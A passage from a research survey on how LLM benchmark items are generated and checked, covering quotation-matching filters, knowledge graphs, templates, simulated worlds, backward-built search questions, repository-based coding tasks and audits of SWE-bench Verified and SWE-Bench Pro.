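Splitting can also cut a piece of evidence in half, though this seems to be rare. In *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Singh (2026) tried nine combinations of text extraction and splitting on four Indian government documents. On average, between 98.3% and 99.8% of the required evidence was present in at least one passage. Each piece of evidence came from a single paragraph or table row, so longer arguments might be split more often.

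For questions meant to combine several passages, YourBench draws passages at random and joins them. The generator then has to connect passages that may be unrelated.

### From topic to item

Majurski and Matuszek have a model list the topics in a passage that would make good, difficult questions for an expert. Without this list, a generator tends to return to the most obvious fact in the passage. The same model then writes one question per topic, along with the answer and a justification for it. The tested models are not given the justification, which is only there to make wrong answer keys less likely.

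YourBench requires the generator to copy the exact words from the passage that support its answer. Its prompt also includes instructions to give a question type and a difficulty rating, and to write nothing if the passage contains only menus or advertising. Several models write questions from the same passage, and the program pools the results.

Without further guidance, a generator tends to write long, specific questions that few users would ask. Filice, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings*, compared such questions with ones experts had written about COVID-19 research. One expert asked "What is RANBP2?", while a plain prompt produced questions with several clauses about transmission routes and risk factors. For each question, their tool, DataMorgana, randomly picks categories such as factual or open-ended, and novice or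 expert. *chATLAS* (2026), which describes an assistant for physicists on the ATLAS experiment, uses a similar method with personas ranging from new students to specialists.

Greater variety made the questions less well grounded in their source passages. On the COVID-19 papers, a model judge gave DataMorgana's questions an average of 0.89 for whether the passage answered them, against 0.98 for questions from the plain prompt. On documents from a government service for citizens, the scores were 0.82 and 0.96. A question that suits a novice or an open discussion may not have its answer in the passage the program happened to select.

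### Matching quotations to the source

A generator can invent a quotation as easily as it can invent an answer, so a program has to look for each quotation in the source. An exact search is too strict, since text extracted from a PDF often contains broken words and stray hyphens. YourBench uses fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences. For a quotation *c*ᵢ and a source passage *c*, it computes

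PartialRatio(*c*ᵢ, *c*) = the maximum, over all stretches *s* of *c*, of 2 × *M*(*c*ᵢ, *s*) / (|*c*ᵢ| + |*s*|)

Here |*c*ᵢ| and |*s*| are the lengths of the two strings, and *M* is the length of the text they share. A perfect copy scores 1. If an item has *N* quotations, its score is their average:

Score = (1/*N*) × [PartialRatio(*c*₁, *c*) + … + PartialRatio(*c*ₙ, *c*)]

An item with no quotations scores 0, and the program keeps only items that score above 0.85. The paper's definition multiplies each ratio by 100 but still gives the threshold as 0.85, so the version here omits the factor of 100.

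The paper also defines *M* in two ways. One requires matching characters to appear in the same order but allows gaps between them, while the other requires them to form a single unbroken block. If a 100-character quotation has one wrong character in the middle, the first definition gives 0.99 and the second about 0.5. Anyone reproducing the filter needs to check which definition the code uses.

Because quotation scores are averaged, an item with three exact quotations and a fourth that scores 0.5 gets 0.875 and passes, even though the fourth may be largely invented. Requiring every quotation to pass would prevent this, but it would also reject more items because of extraction errors.

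*ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) handles extraction errors differently. Its benchmark has 6,211 model-written items about 494 research papers. The program first cleans up both the quotation and the paper, for example by repairing hyphenated words and standardising quotation marks, then looks for the quotation in the cleaned text. Imran and Solanky decided against comparing embeddings because an invented quotation on the right topic can have an embedding very close to that of real text.

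Singh had the generator copy its evidence word for word, and a program discarded any item whose evidence it couldn't find in the document. Singh used a looser rule later, when testing whether search systems retrieved the right passage. A passage could count as a match if it contained at least 80% of the words in the evidence, in any order. This could be a problem in regulations, because a passage with every word of a ten-word prohibition except "not" would still match.

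### An exact quotation for a wrong answer

Even an exact match shows only that the quotation exists. For example, the passage about the French campaigns in North America from which a model wrote the Louisbourg question begins, "In 1756 and 1757 the French captured forts Oswego and William Henry". A generator could ask in what year the French captured Fort William Henry, give "1756" as the key, and quote those words as evidence. The quotation would match exactly, but it doesn't establish which fort was captured in which year.

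All 67 characters of the quotation match the source. Its ratio is 2 × 67 / (67 + 67) = 1, the highest possible score, so the item passes the filter. But the key, "1756", is wrong because the fort fell in 1757. The quotation contains two years and two forts without stating which year goes with which fort. A careful reader might assume that the years and forts are in the same order, which gives the right answer, but the quotation doesn't support "1756".

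The filter can't detect this because neither the question nor the answer appears in the formula. The score would still be 1 if the key were "1757" or "1912". Finding the error requires a grounding check, which a string-matching program can't do.

The same gap affects one of ResearchQA's measures. Some of its questions have a false premise, such as a question about the placebo group in a study that had none. A model gets full marks on this measure if it refuses to answer, or if every passage it quotes appears in the paper. A model would therefore also get full marks if it made up a result for the placebo group and quoted a genuine but irrelevant sentence.

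### What reviewers found in YourBench

For YourBench, 20 trained annotators reviewed 2,000 questions, with three rating each one. By majority vote, they judged about 85% valid. The questions had already passed the automatic filters, so roughly one in seven had a problem that string matching had not caught.

A valid question had to be clear and sensible, and the source had to contain a definite answer. The criteria did not require a correct answer key, so the 85% is not the share of items with correct keys. The Fort William Henry question might fail because the passage is ambiguous, but if a reviewer thought the passage gave a definite year, the question would pass even with "1756" as its key.

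It is also an average over many generators that differed considerably. OpenAI's o3 mini had the highest validity, at 96%, but the least varied questions. Qwen2.5 32B had the most varied questions and a validity of 81%. DeepSeek V3 was close to the top on variety and had a validity of 90%, so builders don't always have to give up one for the other. DataMorgana's lower answerability scores are another sign that variety and validity can conflict.

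Using several generators also produces duplicates. YourBench compares the embeddings of the questions, groups those with a similarity above 0.9, and keeps one question from each group, with a weight equal to the group's size. This reduces testing costs, but a fact that five generators all asked about still counts five times. If generators tend to pick obvious facts, those facts will dominate the score even after the duplicates are removed. Majurski and Matuszek also tried removing duplicate topics with embeddings, but found no satisfying improvement and left the step out.

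### Starting from claims that already have sources

YourBench lets the generator decide which facts to ask about. Do and colleagues instead start from Wikipedia sentences with citations, where an editor has already matched a claim to a source. A program keeps only complete sentences and splits each one at its citation marks, so every claim stays with its own sources. A model then rewrites the claims so they make sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with the person's name.

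Next, the program downloads the cited pages, and a model decides whether each page explicitly supports its claim. Many don't, though rarely because the editor made a mistake. Some pages have gone offline, others load their content dynamically, so the program retrieves only part of the text, and some present the evidence in video or audio that the program can't read. Do and colleagues keep a claim only if at least one retrieved page supports it. This check removes some true claims and favours facts on stable pages of plain text, but without it the benchmark would include claims that its stored evidence doesn't support.

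A model then turns each claim into a small knowledge graph, a set of things, or nodes, linked in pairs by relations. One example in the paper is the claim that Vannevar Bush's 1945 article *As We May Think* popularised the idea of using computers to search for information. Its graph links the article to the idea, to Bush and to 1945. The program masks one node, and the model writes a question about it. If the article is masked, the question could be "Which article by Vannevar Bush popularised the idea of searching for information with computers?"

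The masked node must be a single named entity that appears in every part of the claim. The program chooses this node, so the answer is fixed before the model writes any question. Other benchmark builders extend this principle to larger solution graphs. For a two-step question, the program joins two graphs only if the masked node of one appears in the other. This ensures that the steps are connected, whereas random passages may be unrelated.

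The program can also disguise details to make a question harder. It might replace "30 November 2024" with "9 months ago", counting from a reference date of 29 September 2025. Do and colleagues give the tested models this date, but the answer key may be wrong if someone later reuses the question without it. To create false-premise questions, the program changes a detail, such as the country, at random, which could occasionally produce a true premise.

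At the end, a model checks whether each question has only one answer. The process produced 1,838 questions from 2,000 articles and cost about $18.

Two students reviewed each of 200 sampled items, discussed any disagreements, and accepted 189. Ten of the other 11 had badly formed questions, mostly because of mistakes in building the graph, and one had more than one possible answer. This is a good result, but the students compared the answer key with the claim from Wikipedia, not with the web page cited for it. If the model had wrongly decided that a page supported a claim, the students would not have caught the error.

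### Correct answers without support

Majurski and Matuszek had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b write questions from six open textbooks. They then checked 20 items from each subject themselves, reviewing correctness and support separately.

| Subject | Correct question and answer | Fully supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Physics | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Chemistry | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
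| Computer science | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Mathematics | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Psychology | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Total | 111 of 120 | 104 of 120 |

Nine errors in 120 items is 7.5%, but with a sample this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. The rates for individual subjects are even less certain. In psychology, more items were supported than correct, so at least one supported item had a wrong answer.

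Most of the unsupported items contained information that the generator had added from outside the passage. One chemistry question, about the melting of sodium chloride at 500 °C and 700 °C, used a free energy equation that was not in the passage. Its answer key said that melting is spontaneous at 700 °C. The reviewers marked this answer as correct but unsupported, but it is wrong because sodium chloride melts at about 801 °C.

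The reviewers made the opposite mistake on another chemistry item. The textbook says chromium in stainless steel forms "an oxide layer", and the generator wrote "chromium oxide". They called this wrong because it changed the text, but the layer is chromium oxide. The item had another serious flaw, so it would have failed anyway. These two cases show why support is useful even when reviewers know the subject, because a reviewer can decide whether a passage contains a melting point without knowing the melting point.

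Whether an item is supported can also be a matter of judgement. The totals include 14 supported physics items, while the published item-by-item list has 15.

### Other ways in which items fail

Capable generators also add knowledge that isn't in the source. In Majurski and Matuszek's earlier tests on short passages, the capable o4-mini scored lower for grounding than some smaller models because it expanded on the passage with knowledge from its training, while smaller models more often just rephrased the text. Microsoft's phi-4 often invented content unrelated to the passage. Given a paragraph about Queen Victoria's lonely childhood, it wrote a question about how the British Empire's educational policies shaped leadership for the 21st century. DeclineCraft's builders had to remove 21 malformed questions from their video game benchmark, including some about items that don't exist in the game,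 such as steel. Better models will probably invent less, but they also have more knowledge to add.

Another common failure is a question that refers to a text the tested model can't see. This was the other flaw in the stainless steel item, which began "Based on the descriptions provided" and asked how the text characterised two protective films, one of them on the Statue of Liberty. A model could know all the relevant chemistry and still be unable to answer. Both faulty computer science items failed for the same reason. The generator has the passage in its prompt, so a reference to "the text" makes sense there.

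Builders can tell the generator to put all the necessary context into the question, but this can make questions too easy. Majurski and Matuszek found that generators given this instruction wrote longer questions than people did, and that tested models tended to do better on the longest ones. GPT-4.1 mini put so much context into its questions that nearly every tested model scored close to 100% on them. The extra detail may help tested models recall material from their training data.

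Some questions are ambiguous or have several right answers. One mathematics item asked for an equation whose only apparent solution is a value that the equation doesn't allow. The answer key was (x − 1)/(x − 1) = 2, which works, but so do countless other equations that a scorer expecting that one would reject. A less obvious case in AutoBencher asks what major advantage Fordism brought to industrial production. The key is that it reduced the manpower a factory needed, but lower prices or faster production would also be reasonable answers. The generator took one advantage from its article and wrote the question as if it were the only one.

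Documents other than the recorded source may also answer the question. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) tests searches through 500,000 company documents, and its builders expected some questions to have equally good answers in more than one document. They ran several search systems, had three model judges assess the retrieved documents, and discarded questions whose recorded sources needed correcting. IRB probably has this problem too. When GPT-5 couldn't answer a question from memory and the search missed the recorded pages, it still answered correctly 53.7% of the time. Other pages must often have contained the answer or enough clues to work it out. A benchmark that gives credit only for finding the recorded page would count these searches as failures.

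Errors in the source are the hardest to catch, because the item then agrees with its evidence. One physics question in the review gave renewables as 2.4% of Germany's electricity in 2020 and asked what a target of 65% by 2030 would imply. The expected answer was that the target required a 27-fold increase, which would be extremely difficult. The arithmetic is right, and the reviewers marked the item as correct and supported, though they noted that the textbook's table left out some renewable sources. Renewables supplied more than 40% of Germany's electricity in 2020. A model that used the correct figure and called the target ambitious but realistic would be marked wrong.

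## Fixing the answer before writing the question

A generator given a textbook passage can still write a wrong answer key, as one did for the melting point of sodium chloride. Builders can avoid some of these errors by first looking up or computing an answer, then having a person, a program or a model write a question that leads to it. Do and colleagues did this on a small scale when they masked one node in the graph of a Wikipedia claim. Other builders start from databases, arithmetic templates, simulated worlds or chains of web pages.

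### From a table to a question

Suppose a builder has a database of African countries that includes these rows.

| Country | Area (million km²) | Population, 2024 (millions) | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 2.38 | 47 | Algiers |
| DR Congo | 2.34 | 109 | Kinshasa |
| Nigeria | 0.92 | 233 | Abuja |
| South Africa | 1.22 | 64 | Pretoria |

A program searches a table for the African country with the largest area, Algeria, and reads off its capital, Algiers, as the answer key. A model then only has to put the two steps into words: "What is the capital of the African country with the largest area?" The key doesn't depend on the model's memory, and anyone can check it by rerunning the query.

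Now suppose the model shortens the question to "What is the capital of Africa's largest country?" Nigeria is the largest by population, so "Abuja" is a defensible answer, but a scorer that accepts only "Algiers" will mark it wrong. The query is still correct, so rerunning it can't reveal the error, which arose when the model turned "largest area" into "largest".

The table may also be incomplete, and a program can check whether an answer is unique only among the facts the table contains. If the row for South Africa lists only Pretoria as the capital, the program would report that the answer is unique, even though Cape Town and Bloemfontein are also capitals.

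Databases also go out of date. Sudan was Africa's largest country by area until South Sudan became independent in 2011, so a 2010 copy of the table would give Khartoum as the capital of the largest country. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a set of 335 human-written search questions about recent facts, takes its starting points from six regularly updated sources on subjects such as films, sport and earthquakes. It leaves out any event whose answer might change within 90 days, such as a film's total box-office takings. This keeps the answer keys stable for a while but rules out questions about current standings, which people often ask.

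### Templates with sampled values

A template gets its answer from a formula instead of a table. Take the problem "Sofia packs 48 eggs into boxes of 6. How many boxes does she need?" A builder replaces the name and both numbers with variables, and the answer key becomes the number of eggs divided by the number per box. A program can then sample new values and compute a new key each time. The template also needs constraints on the values, because with 50 eggs the formula gives 8.33 boxes, but Sofia needs 9.

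For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote templates for 100 of GSM8K's word problems and generated 50 versions of each to test whether models could solve the problems or had only memorised them. Accuracy varied across the 50 resulting sets, although only names and values had changed. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was towards the high end of the scores on the new versions. They took this as evidence of limits in the models' logical reasoning.

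Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of those models, all open-weight and now old. They used a statistical model that allows some problems to be harder than others, and found a significant change for only 8 of the 20. The sampled numbers also tended to be larger than the ones in GSM8K, and once the researchers accounted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. A non-significant result doesn't rule out a smaller drop in the other models. But the templates had changed the difficulty of the arithmetic as well as the wording, so a lower score was weak evidence about reasoning. This doesn't affect the answer keys, which can be right in every version even when the versions aren't equally hard.

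Other builders generate the structure of a problem as well as its values. In *DyVal* (2023), Zhu and colleagues used a program to build a graph of linked steps, and could make a problem harder by adding steps. The more recent *LPDS* (2026) varies a problem's difficulty while preserving its logic. It combines the GSM-Symbolic templates with two other collections, FinChain and EngTrace, whose templates don't derive from an existing benchmark. It adds names and objects to the GSM-Symbolic templates but keeps the original number ranges, so any comparison with GSM8K would probably also be affected by the shift towards larger numbers.

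Some problems don't fit a template. *VAR-MATH* (2025) converted 86 of 100 problems from three US mathematics competitions into templates. It converted 37 of 40 from the easier competition, but only 24 of 30 and 25 of 30 from the two harder ones. A benchmark made only of templates may therefore leave out some of the problems that best separate strong models.

### Simulated worlds

A benchmark builder who invents the whole world that a question is about has a complete record of its facts. Those facts can't change without the builder's knowledge, and there are no unrecorded ones that could make a second answer correct.

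Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built CAME-Bench this way in *Grounding Agent Memory in Contextual Intent*. It tests how well AI systems keep track of details over a long debate or trip-planning conversation. The travel world contains 100 places to stay, 100 restaurants and 100 attractions. Their names are adapted from Greek mythology, and their prices and ratings are invented. A program plans the conversation as a series of operations, such as proposing a hotel, asking about its price, comparing options and choosing one. Rules keep the operations in a sensible order, so nobody can choose a hotel before someone has proposed it.

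A language model then turns each operation into a sentence. Next, a model replaces some names with references such as "the second hotel I mentioned for Day 1" to make the conversation harder to follow. To answer "What is the final hotel chosen for Day 1?", the builders look up the relevant operations instead of interpreting the conversation. Another model, GPT-4o mini, writes the answer from those operations and could still introduce an error.

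The answer key is useful only if the prose matches the operations. If the plan records a final decision for one hotel but the sentence only calls it appealing, a careful reader will give a different answer from the key. Yang and colleagues sampled 200 pairs of operations and sentences and had a model judge whether each sentence expressed its operation. The model judged that 199 did.

That is a good result for single sentences, but it is less informative about references. Whether "the second hotel I mentioned" picks out one hotel depends on everything the speaker said earlier, which a judge can't tell from one operation and one sentence. The researchers' other check covers this better, because volunteers read whole conversations and answered the questions themselves, matching 98.25% of the keys. However, they read only 4 of the 14 conversations, all from the shortest group, which averages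 about 23,000 tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word). The longest conversations average 408,000 tokens, so a reference has many more chances to become ambiguous.

### Search questions written backwards

Many facts on the web aren't in any single database, so a benchmark builder has to assemble the steps from separate pages. BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark of 1,266 difficult search questions, had people do this by hand. According to *LakeQA* (2026), annotators began with a known fact and added conditions until only that fact met them all. They checked that up to five simple searches didn't reveal the answer and that leading models of the time failed to find it. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the annotators added more conditions.

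Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *K-BrowseComp*, give a Korean example whose answer is the title of a poem, "Flowers Rising Upward". The question asks for the thirteenth poem in a poet's tenth collection, and identifies the poet only by a work in question 29 of a 2018 mock exam. It counts only collections published in the poet's lifetime. Without that restriction, a posthumous book could change which collection is the tenth.

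A link between two facts may have one result in one direction and many in the other. A person has one birthplace, but thousands of people may share it. If a builder starts with a person and writes a question that works back from their birthplace, the question needs further conditions to pick out that person. Confirming that the intended answer meets all the conditions is easy, but ruling out every other answer is much harder.

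Models now write such questions too. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a program that starts from a web page, finds an entity there, searches for a new page about it, picks a related entity and repeats this up to ten times. A model then writes one question that requires following the chain in reverse. The developers made 10,000 of these questions to produce training data, so a few faulty ones would matter less than they would in a benchmark.

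For a benchmark, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, divided the work among three agents. They drew their starting points from the live web because a fixed knowledge graph might contain stale facts. The first agent gathers facts, preferably ones that became available after 1 January 2026, and writes a question. The second removes unreliable facts and older ones that are too well known. The third translates the question into a graph with three operations:

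- Projection follows a relation, for example from the Turing Award to its winners.
- Intersection keeps what two sets share, such as the winners who are women.
- Complement keeps everything outside a set, such as people who have never won.

Ordinary graph software then checks for redundant conditions and shortcuts to the answer. The third agent passes the findings to the first, which revises the question, and the cycle runs at least five times. The graph describes the question's structure but, unlike a database query, can't compute the answer.

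To find questions with a second valid answer, Wang and colleagues had six models attempt each question three times. They dropped a question if more than 80% of the 18 attempts (at least 15) gave the same answer and it differed from the key. A question with two valid answers would therefore stay in if the attempts split evenly between them.

Human reviewers then compared 400 of the 800 questions with the evidence the agents had gathered. All the answers followed from the evidence, but only 94.2% of the evidence lists were entirely correct, and 90.8% of the questions were unambiguous and consistent with their evidence. 87.8% of the questions passed every check. The reviewers didn't run new web searches, so they could have missed other correct answers outside the recorded evidence.

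*LiveBrowseComp* uses a more thorough check. Several models generate alternative answers to each question, and people test every alternative against all of the question's conditions. This can find a second answer that only one model produced, but people have to spend time on every question.

Selecting hard questions can also work against uniqueness. Besides 300 human-written questions, Lee and colleagues made a separate set by giving Claude Opus 4.7 a web page and having it write a question backwards from it. They kept a question only if it passed three filters:

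- A few searches did not reveal the answer.
- A model with the full page could find the answer.
- Two other models, which could search but had no direct access to the page, both failed.

Only 100 of 268 questions passed the filters. The second filter confirms that the page contains the answer, but it doesn't rule out a different answer on another page. If both models find a second valid answer, they count as having failed, and the question passes the third filter. The agent also had to attribute each failure to a known type of mistake, which may catch some of these cases, although the same agent had written the question. For the human-written set, the researchers investigated every case where a model gave a definite answer that differed from the key.

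### FLAME: a solution graph from a textbook

Textbooks explain methods, which a benchmark builder can't query like a table. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) therefore had a model write the solution before the question. Their framework, FLAME, generated 1,854 multiple-choice items on machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance from 84 chapters of five textbooks, for $515.

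Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro summarises a chapter's concepts, rules and procedures and records which ones depend on which. It then writes a solution graph, in which each node is an intermediate result and each arrow is a step that uses something from the chapter to reach the next result. Islam and colleagues prompt it to include at least four to six connected steps that combine several concepts. Gemini then writes a question whose solution follows the graph, with four specific options and "None of the above". They chose this order because questions written directly from a chapter were often only superficially related to it.

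One item describes a small transformer layer and asks for an intermediate output for the second of three tokens. Its graph has 12 nodes. The first establishes that the second token can use information only from itself and the token before it. Later nodes compute the outputs of two parallel parts of the layer and combine them, and the last adds the original input to give [0, −4, 22, −7]. The wrong options correspond to specific mistakes. Forgetting the final addition gives [0, −5, 22, −7], and letting the second token use information from the third gives an option with fractions.

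Claude Opus 4.6 then checks whether each step follows from the previous ones and whether exactly one option matches the result. It is told to validate the solution it receives rather than solve the problem from scratch, on the principle that checking a step is easier than finding it. If it finds a fault, it can rewrite the graph, the options and the answer key, so the answer to some items may change after Gemini has written the question.

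Gemini then edits the question three more times, to shorten it, remove references to the textbook and fix unclear wording. Claude's final check covers the format, the options and the type of thinking the question requires, but its prompt doesn't include the solution graph, so it could miss an edit that removes a condition the solution needs.

Also unlike a template, FLAME doesn't use a program to compute the answer key. Gemini writes each intermediate result, and a second model approves it. To see how often both models were wrong, Islam and colleagues had one expert in machine learning and one in finance solve a sample of the problems and compare their answers with the keys. This took about 24 minutes per problem.

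The experts reviewed a random sample of items and an extra sample of items on which Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had been marked wrong. A strong model that correctly answers an item with a wrong key will be marked wrong, so the extra sample should contain more wrong keys.

| Benchmark | Items | Wrong keys in random sample | Wrong keys in extra sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 970 | 3 of 100 | 1 of 15 |
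| Corporate finance | 685 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 47 |
| Personal finance | 199 | 0 of 22 | 1 of 26 |

All three errors in the random machine-learning sample involved a missing or misapplied constant, normalisation or scaling factor in a theorem or bound. Every later step can follow correctly from such a mistake, which may be why the step-by-step check didn't catch these errors.

The random samples contained no wrong keys in finance, but a sample of 22 could easily miss a low error rate, and the extra sample for personal finance did contain a wrong key. The extra samples can also miss errors, because the models that pick out suspicious items are the same ones that wrote and checked the keys. If both models repeat a mistake when they take the test, the item looks correctly answered and can't enter the extra sample, so only the random sample can reveal the mistake.

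Islam and colleagues compare their results with published error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions, and suggest that the solution graphs account for the difference. Their 3% error rate in machine learning is also lower than the 7.5% that Majurski and Matuszek found in textbook items from a single, weaker model. But these studies differ in their models, subjects and reviewers. The experts reviewed only items built from solution graphs, so their results can't separate the effect of the graphs from that of using two strong models.

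### Questions nobody would ask

Working backwards from an answer can produce artificial questions. In the transformer item, the numbers include logarithms of 5, 6 and 7, which the layer turns into simple fractions and then whole numbers. Real layers don't produce such tidy results, and a test-taker who expects a tidy answer might rule out the option with fractions without calculating anything.

Lee and colleagues used a simple classifier, based only on the text, to measure how far their machine-written questions differed from the human-written ones. It separated them with an AUC of 0.887, so given one random question from each set, it would identify the machine-written one about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The machine-written questions averaged 248 characters and the human-written ones 174. A third of the machine-written questions were about science, computing or academia,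 compared with 7% of the human-written ones. This difference in topics could explain much of the classifier's success, so the result doesn't prove that the machine-written questions sound unnatural, but it does mean that the two sets test different things. GPT-5.5 answered 46% of the human-written questions correctly and 26% of the machine-written ones, and Lee and colleagues report the scores separately.

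Models can also get used to the style of the questions. Training on search records from the 10,000 questions in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* raised the model's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents, by about 3 percentage points. The gain may come partly from better searching and partly from familiarity with questions that reverse a chain of facts.

Simulated worlds have a similar problem, because a system can suit the world's rules better than real use. Yang and colleagues introduced CAME-Bench alongside their own memory system, STITCH. On the benchmark's longest conversations, STITCH had an F1 score of 0.59, against 0.24 for the best alternative. It also matched or beat every alternative on LongMemEval, a memory benchmark from another team. But on LoCoMo, which tests memory of more social conversations, STITCH answered 70% of the questions correctly,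 while GPT-5 mini answered 81% just by reading the whole conversation.

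## Answers settled by running code or by later events

A database query or a solution graph gives a builder an answer to write down before the test, but some items can be scored without one. A scorer can run a repaired program to check whether it works, or wait to see whether a prediction comes true. These results are hard to dispute, but someone still has to choose the tests that the program must pass or define what counts as the predicted event, and many errors come from those choices.

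### Tasks from repository history

Programmers keep a project's code and a record of every change to it in a repository. On GitHub, a site that hosts repositories, users can report faults in "issues", and developers can propose fixes in "pull requests". Many pull requests also add tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and check its output.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, made test items from software issues that developers had already fixed. The model receives the text of an issue and the code as it was before the fix. It has to write a patch, a set of edits to the code, without seeing the tests. The patch passes if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. The developer's fix shows that the task is possible, but the model may solve it differently.

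Setting up old versions of many projects by hand is slow. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, automated the process for Python. They began with about 450,000 pull requests and kept those that developers had merged, that resolved a single issue, and that changed both code and tests, which left about 153,400. A language model then read each project's setup files and wrote installation instructions, revising them when the installation failed. This worked for at least one task in 31% of repositories. Finally, a program ran the pull request's tests without the fix and then with it, and kept a task only if it met three conditions:

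- At least one test failed without the fix.
- Every test that failed without the fix passed with it.
- Every test that passed without the fix still passed with it.

The result was 21,336 tasks. The conditions show that the tests respond to the developer's fix, but not that they would accept a different correct fix. To estimate that, the researchers trained a model on human reviews of SWE-bench tasks. Its labels for the tests were correct in 67% of 413 validation cases, compared with 56% for a baseline that always gives the more common answer. Its labels for whether the issue was clear enough were 79% correct, compared with 80% for the same kind of baseline. The researchers published the model's labels with the tasks to guide users.

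*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), the newer version, has 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. An agent now works out how to install each project by trying commands and reading the errors. The program runs the project's full test suite, repeats each task three times, and drops any task whose results vary. Three models must also agree that the issue gives enough information.

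Some pull requests come without usable tests. *Scale-SWE*, the system in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), has an agent write the missing tests, so grading depends partly on a model's interpretation of the issue. It also deletes later changes from the tested model's copy of the repository, because they include the fix.

### Injected bugs

A builder can also start with working code and break it. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) first installs a project and confirms that most of its tests pass. A model or a program then introduces bugs. The model rewrites a function, with or without an instruction to make a mistake, or undoes an old pull request. The program makes random changes, such as deleting a loop, or combines several bugs. *SWE-smith* reruns the tests after each change and keeps the change as a task only if at least one test that used to pass now fails.

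When the model was told to introduce a mistake, 56% of its changes broke a test, compared with 35% when it only had to rewrite the function from its description. A change that breaks no test may be harmless or may cause a fault the tests don't cover. The method produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories for $1,360 and roughly 20 hours of one researcher's time. That price includes issue descriptions for only 10,000 of the tasks.

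Each task has a known solution, the original code, so the weak point is the task description. A model writes it from the bug, the test results and the code of one randomly chosen failing test. The median task has six failing tests, so the description could easily omit something that the other five require. Yang and colleagues built the tasks as training data, but a benchmark made this way would have the same problem.

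### A right patch that fails and a wrong one that passes

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a bug report for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy has a function that finds every *x* for which *x*ⁿ leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. A user reported that it missed an answer for *n* = 5, *a* = 289 and *p* = 17. Since 289 is 17 × 17, the remainder is 0, so the function should return *x* = 0. A model that adds this case has done what the issue asks.

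The developer's pull request, however, fixed two other issues in the same function, and its tests cover all three. The model's prompt describes only one of the issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The same function can illustrate the opposite error, in which a wrong patch passes the tests. If the only new test were the user's example, a patch that adds 0 to the list whenever *a* is at least as large as *p* and divisible by *p* would pass, because 289 meets both conditions. But the patch would still miss the answer when *a* is 0, and no test would catch this.

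Wrong patches that pass are fairly common. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches written by an early agent, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed, and a later study of three systems, in which 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated plausible but incorrect patches and added tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that engineers had checked. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed, and the top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Added tests can be too strict, so some of the rejected patches may have been acceptable.

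### Why OpenAI abandoned two coding benchmarks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026, the best scores were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that wasn't in the issue. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution with a different function name caused an error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour, as in the SymPy case. The audited tasks were unusually hard, so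 the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed.

The second reason was leakage. The issues and their fixes are public, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue didn't specify, and GPT-5.2 recalled the release notes that introduced it in its reasoning. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about the tasks. Each could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Flawed tests make memorization more useful, because a model that has memorized the developer's code can meet a requirement that nobody could work out from the issue.

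In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the recommendation lasted five months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

This audit started from all 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one, agents with access to the code ran tests and investigated failures several times over, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task, forming a view before they saw the filter's analysis, and found 249,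 or 34.1%. Most of the problems were of four types:

- The tests enforce details that the instructions don't specify.
- The instructions leave out a requirement that a solver couldn't reasonably infer.
- The tests cover too little, so an incomplete solution passes.
- The instructions point towards the wrong behaviour.

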